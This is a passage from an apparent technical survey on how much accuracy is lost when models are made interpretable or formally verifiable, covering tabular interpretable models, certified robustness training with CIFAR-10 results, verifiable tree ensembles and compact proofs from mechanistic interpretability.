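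The set $V$ depends on the verifier and the budget as well as on the models. According to Ladner and colleagues, the time limits for all the problems in one benchmark could total at most six hours in the 2026 verification competition. That allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 problems, so a network that needs four minutes per problem is outside $V$. A slightly faster verifier would put that network in $V$ without retraining.

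Experiments can only estimate these losses in accuracy, because training seldom finds the best model in a set. Measured accuracy can even rise, as in the road-scene study described earlier, where penalties for breaking the rules usually improved it a little. Experiments can also overestimate the loss if researchers tuned the checkable models badly.

A monotone additive model obeys the income rule and is quick to check, so the total accuracy lost by requiring both is at most the gap in accuracy between this model and the most accurate model of any kind. Researchers have long disagreed about how large that gap tends to be.

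### Accuracy and interpretability on tabular data

Rudin and colleagues argue that science has not shown interpretable models to be less accurate in general, provided that the comparison covers all the work of a data project, in which people inspect a model, correct the data and train again. They concede that accuracy almost always falls when a model has to be sparse, particularly when it has to be extremely small. Their claim is about interpretable models in general, so a three-line rule list may still do worse than a larger model.

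Rudin supports the claim with her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the records included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance much more, and the most accurate predictors were sparse models.

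This is good evidence that a readable model helps people find mistakes in data. It is weaker evidence about which model to deploy, since a developer could use a readable model to help clean the data and then train an opaque one on it. A difference of one percentage point can also matter, since for a lender with 200,000 applicants a year it means 2,000 more wrong predictions.

Rudin convincingly criticises the view that models must lose accuracy to become easier to explain. She points out that a well-known diagram from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, but has no units on its axes and isn't based on data. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network.

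In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of modern, interpretable additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data.

*TabArena*, a benchmark that Erickson and colleagues launched in the same year, is less favourable to interpretable models, because its leading methods are all opaque. Boosted trees remained strong, but neural networks caught up when given more computing time and combined in ensembles. On smaller datasets, foundation models, which are networks already trained on many other tables, did best. Combining different kinds of model improved the results further.

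The two studies are compatible, because a method can rank first by a very small margin. Together they suggest that requiring interpretability often reduces accuracy only slightly on tabular data, but that the loss is not always zero. The lender may be able to enforce the income rule without even that loss. A boosted ensemble with monotone splits is opaque but obeys the rule by construction, and in Yang and colleagues' simulated credit data, the constraint left performance about the same.

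### Images and text

Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage over other methods for images, sound and text. They argue that interpretable neural networks can match opaque ones, and cite several computer vision designs that gained interpretability without losing accuracy.

"Interpretable" has a weaker meaning in computer vision than in the tabular case. The bird classifier described earlier, for instance, still relies on opaque layers to measure similarity. Such a network can be as accurate as an ordinary one and just as hard to verify, so we can learn little from the computer vision evidence about how much making a model checkable reduces its accuracy.

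The case is weaker still for text, since the designs that Rudin and colleagues cite on this point are for images. No model whose whole calculation a person can follow comes close to current language models at writing or answering questions, so an interpretable model can't realistically replace an opaque one for those tasks.

### How certified training works

Researchers have measured the accuracy lost by making models checkable, most thoroughly for image classifiers. The usual rule is that the predicted class must stay correct when each colour value in an image changes by at most $\varepsilon$. A verifier usually runs out of time on a network trained without verification in mind. Certified training adjusts the weights until a simple bound or a short search is enough to prove that the rule holds.

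The bound generally comes from interval arithmetic, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as the core of all recent leading methods. It gives a lower limit on the margin $m$ by which the correct class beats its rival across all permitted changes. With two classes, the standard training loss is

$$\ln(1 + e^{-m}).$$

Suppose the margin is 2 on the original image, and interval arithmetic shows only that no permitted change can take it below −1. The ordinary loss is about 0.13, but the loss at the lower limit is about 1.31. Certified training reduces the loss at the lower limit, which raises that limit. A lower limit above zero proves that no permitted change alters the prediction.

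Because interval bounds are loose, a network trained only on them becomes overcautious. Suppose a strong attack on the same image can reduce the margin only to 1.5, where the loss is about 0.20. The true worst case lies somewhere between 0.20 and 1.31. A method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes the two:

$$\alpha \cdot \text{loss at the interval bound} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{loss under attack}.$$

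*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) sets $\alpha$ to 0.004 for changes of up to 2/255 and to 0.5 for changes of up to 8/255. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only for a small box of inputs around the input the attack found. That box may miss the true worst case, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

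Interval bounds have worked better in training than tighter bounds. De Palma attributes this to interval bounds being smoother and more continuous as the weights change.

### Results on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs, with 10,000 images for testing. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly. Provable accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change to the image alters the answer.

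The table combines results from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) with results De Palma reports. IBP is the oldest of these methods and relies mainly on interval bounds. CC-Dist is De Palma's own method, and SortNet uses a special architecture. Researchers train a separate network for each value of $\varepsilon$.

| Method | Ordinary, 2/255 | Provable, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Provable, 8/255 |
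|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.4% | 55.5% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

A change of 2/255 is barely visible, yet the best networks in the table are proven to withstand it on fewer than two thirds of the test images. At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues found only marginal progress since interval-bound training began in 2019, and the older methods were still competitive when properly tuned.

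Each method can trade ordinary accuracy for provable accuracy, so no single row describes it fully. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which improving one kind of accuracy means losing some of the other. They also found that earlier researchers had overestimated how much accuracy is lost by making networks checkable. With better settings, CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, improved from 71.5% ordinary and 54.0% provable accuracy at 2/255 to 76.8% and 59.9%.

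Choosing settings using the test images also makes the results look too good. Kaulen and colleagues did this, as did De Palma and most earlier researchers. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. Retraining with a different random seed also moved the figures by up to about half a point, so the differences between SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-Dist in provable accuracy at 2/255 mean little.

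### Separating the two prices

De Palma's experiments help separate the accuracy lost by making a network checkable from the accuracy lost by imposing the rule itself. CC-Dist trains a student network to imitate the internal features of a teacher with the same architecture. The teacher was trained on attacked images, without interval bounds. The table compares one teacher and student at each value of $\varepsilon$. The last column covers only the first 500 test images, because verifying the teachers takes so long.

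| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Student, 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Student, 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The teacher at 2/255 resists attacks slightly better than the student, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about it in ten minutes per image. Making the network checkable lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.7 percentage points at 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255. If the teachers are as robust as the attacks suggest, these losses are mostly due to the requirement that the network be checkable.

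That condition is uncertain. An attack can show that a network fails but can't prove that it is robust, so 73.3% is an upper limit on the teacher's true robustness, and the proofs give a lower limit of about 1%. If stronger attacks exist, the rule causes part of the loss instead. The rule also seems to reduce accuracy considerably. Networks trained only for ordinary accuracy exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, although many of them are much larger than De Palma's seven-layer networks.

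More computing time would not reduce the accuracy lost to checkability by much. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and obtained the same Pareto fronts on CIFAR-10. If a network can't be verified on an image within 100 seconds, it usually can't be verified within 1,000 either. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

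Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report the opposite pattern in *Veriphi*. On CIFAR-10, they certified 94% "at small perturbations" with training on attacked images, and almost nothing with interval-bound training. The 94% is hard to reconcile with De Palma's 1.2% unless the perturbations in *Veriphi* were much smaller than 2/255, since almost any network is easy to verify over a tiny enough range. Poor tuning may also have weakened the interval-bound networks, which reached 78% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where Kaulen and colleagues reached 94% with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

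### Networks that limit their own sensitivity

Some architectures make the search unnecessary. If a network's margin can change only at a limited rate, a program can compare the margin with the largest possible change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how such networks provide a certificate using only the computation needed to run the network once. Every network of this type is in $V$, so the accuracy lost to checkability is whatever is lost by restricting the architecture.

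SortNet, one such network, has about five points more provable accuracy than the ReLU networks at 8/255, with similar ordinary accuracy. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations in this range. At 2/255, however, SortNet is clearly worse than SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-Dist on both measures.

Most work on these architectures limits the total length of the change instead of the change in each colour value. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports results for lengths of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a length of about 111/255. When the researchers scaled up their networks and added training data, ordinary accuracy continued to rise but provable accuracy fell, so larger models may widen the gap.

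### Tree ensembles built for fast verification

Checking an ensemble of trees is NP-complete because one change to the input can affect many trees at once. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), Calzavara and colleagues prevent this by requiring that whenever two different trees split on the same feature, their thresholds are more than $2k$ apart, where $k$ is the most an attacker can change each feature. They call the result a large-spread ensemble.

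Suppose an applicant can misstate their income by up to 500. One tree splits at 30,000 and another at 30,800. An applicant with an income of 30,400 can cross either threshold, but not both at once, so a verifier has to consider the trees together. If the second tree splits at 31,500 instead, no applicant is within 500 of both thresholds. Changing a feature can then affect at most one tree, so the verifier can find the worst case for each tree separately. The work grows with the total number of leaves instead of the number of combinations.

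The restriction limits what the ensemble can learn. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and $k$ is 0.05, at most ten trees can split on it. Calzavara and colleagues report that a verifier can check their ensembles in seconds, with a loss of ordinary accuracy that they consider acceptable. The ensembles also resisted attacks better than conventional ones, so part of the loss comes from obeying the robustness rule.

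The original method covers ensembles in which each tree has one vote. A later paper, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, extends it to boosted ensembles, which add the trees' outputs together. Verification still takes polynomial time when the attacker has a separate limit for each feature, but it is NP-hard when the limit is on the total change, under the standard measures of that total.

An architecture that makes one rule quick to check may not help with another. Large spread, for example, does not help with the lender's income rule, which compares applicants whose incomes may differ by any amount. $k$ would have to cover the whole range of incomes, so only one tree could use income.

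### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

All these methods make a model checkable by changing it. Understanding an existing model could instead let us find a shorter proof, which would enlarge $V$ without reducing accuracy. Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

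"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers trained to return the largest number in a short list. With four positions and 64 possible numbers, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, lists. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all of them, but each added position multiplies the number of runs by 64.

The network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, which allows a shorter proof. The proof can check how much more strongly the network attends to larger numbers and how reliably it copies them, then bound the worst interference from the other positions. This requires far fewer cases than checking every list.

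Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound on accuracy. A mistaken account gives a weak bound but never a false guarantee, because every step of the proof is checked against the actual weights. A person's understanding of a network can thus help verify it even if nobody is sure that understanding is right.

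Follow-up work has reached slightly harder tasks. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Wu and colleagues, studied networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. The resulting proof ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the rest, the explanation was too incomplete to support such a bound. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, by Yip and colleagues, extended the approach to the ReLU layer of a small transformer that does addition in which sums wrap around to zero at a fixed limit.

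These proofs establish a minimum accuracy, which is weaker than a hard constraint. A proof of at least 95% accuracy on 16.8 million lists still allows errors on up to about 840,000 of them. To prove a hard constraint, the same method would have to resolve every case.

The main obstacle to larger networks is the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found no structure in these leftovers that a proof could use, so the proof has to assume that they always combine in the most harmful way. If each of ten layers could double such an error, the bound would grow about a thousandfold, even if the errors nearly cancel in practice. Certified training avoids this problem by changing the weights until crude bounds are tight enough, but this lowers accuracy, as measured on CIFAR-10. So far, researchers have obtained compact proofs without that loss only for networks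 small enough to test on every input.
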